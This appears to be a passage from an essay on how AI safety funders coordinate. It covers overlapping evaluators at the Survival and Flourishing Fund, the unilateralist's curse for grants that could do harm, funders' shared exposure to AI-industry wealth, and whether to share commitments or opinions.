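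Evaluators with little time have to use shortcuts, and they may use the same ones. Mowshowitz (2025) says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond the required hours but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application. The advisory panel raises a similar worry. Survival and Flourishing Corp invited organizations to join the panel if it had recommended them for funding or worked with them before, and three of the four it has named received grants in 2025. Established organizations were therefore helping to judge proposals in their own field.

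The overlap between evaluators is far from complete, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses separate evaluators for its tracks and has publicly asked for suggestions of new evaluators. Its S-process also lets one enthusiastic evaluator fund a project that the others dislike, so it is less uniform than a committee that needs a majority. After Good Ventures left digital minds, other funders entered the field, which is how independent funders are supposed to choose research areas.

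Independent funding decisions also carry a risk when a grant could do harm. If five funders decide independently and each has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fund it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. It is a reason for funders to jointly review the few projects that could do serious harm, such as those the advisory panel examined. The main risk of funding an ordinary interpretability project is wasted money, so overlooking a good project is the greater danger in that case.

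Separate evaluators also don't help if all the money depends on the same industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value, and suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz, the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation all have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. If so, such a fall would force most of the field's funders to cut back at once, however well they had coordinated.

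### Sharing commitments and sharing opinions

A funder can tell others how much it has committed, to whom and for how long, which helps them work out the x in S/x. It can also tell them which niches it thinks are best, and this affects their estimates of S.

The evidence mostly supports sharing commitments, as the two-niche example did. Seeing who had entered helped some of Duffy and Hopkins's groups more than seeing how many had, so a register that names funders and their commitments may be more useful than a total for the niche.

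GiveWell's experience is a reason to publish only firm commitments. If a funder announces a plan that it will drop when someone else pays, others have no reason to trust the figure and may wait to give. Good Ventures dealt with this by announcing its grants before most individual donors gave.

Sharing opinions early is more dangerous than sharing evidence early, because later funders may follow the opinions and ignore what they know themselves, as in the cascade model. In the S-process, evaluators give figures before discussion, which keeps their judgements partly independent, and the organizers could help other funders by publishing these initial figures. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) instead recommended grants to other donors beyond what Tallinn had funded. This saves those donors a lot of work, but it also extends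 the same twelve people's influence to money that wasn't part of the round.

Funders can't fully separate sharing their commitments from sharing their opinions, because a $5 million commitment also reveals that somebody thinks a niche is worth $5 million. Nobody has tested either kind of sharing among AI safety funders, so the evidence comes from models, laboratory games and a charity evaluator. Still, a funder who knows that a niche has just received $5 million, and why, can subtract the money from the funding gap and check the reasons herself, neither of which she can do if she sees only a recommendation.
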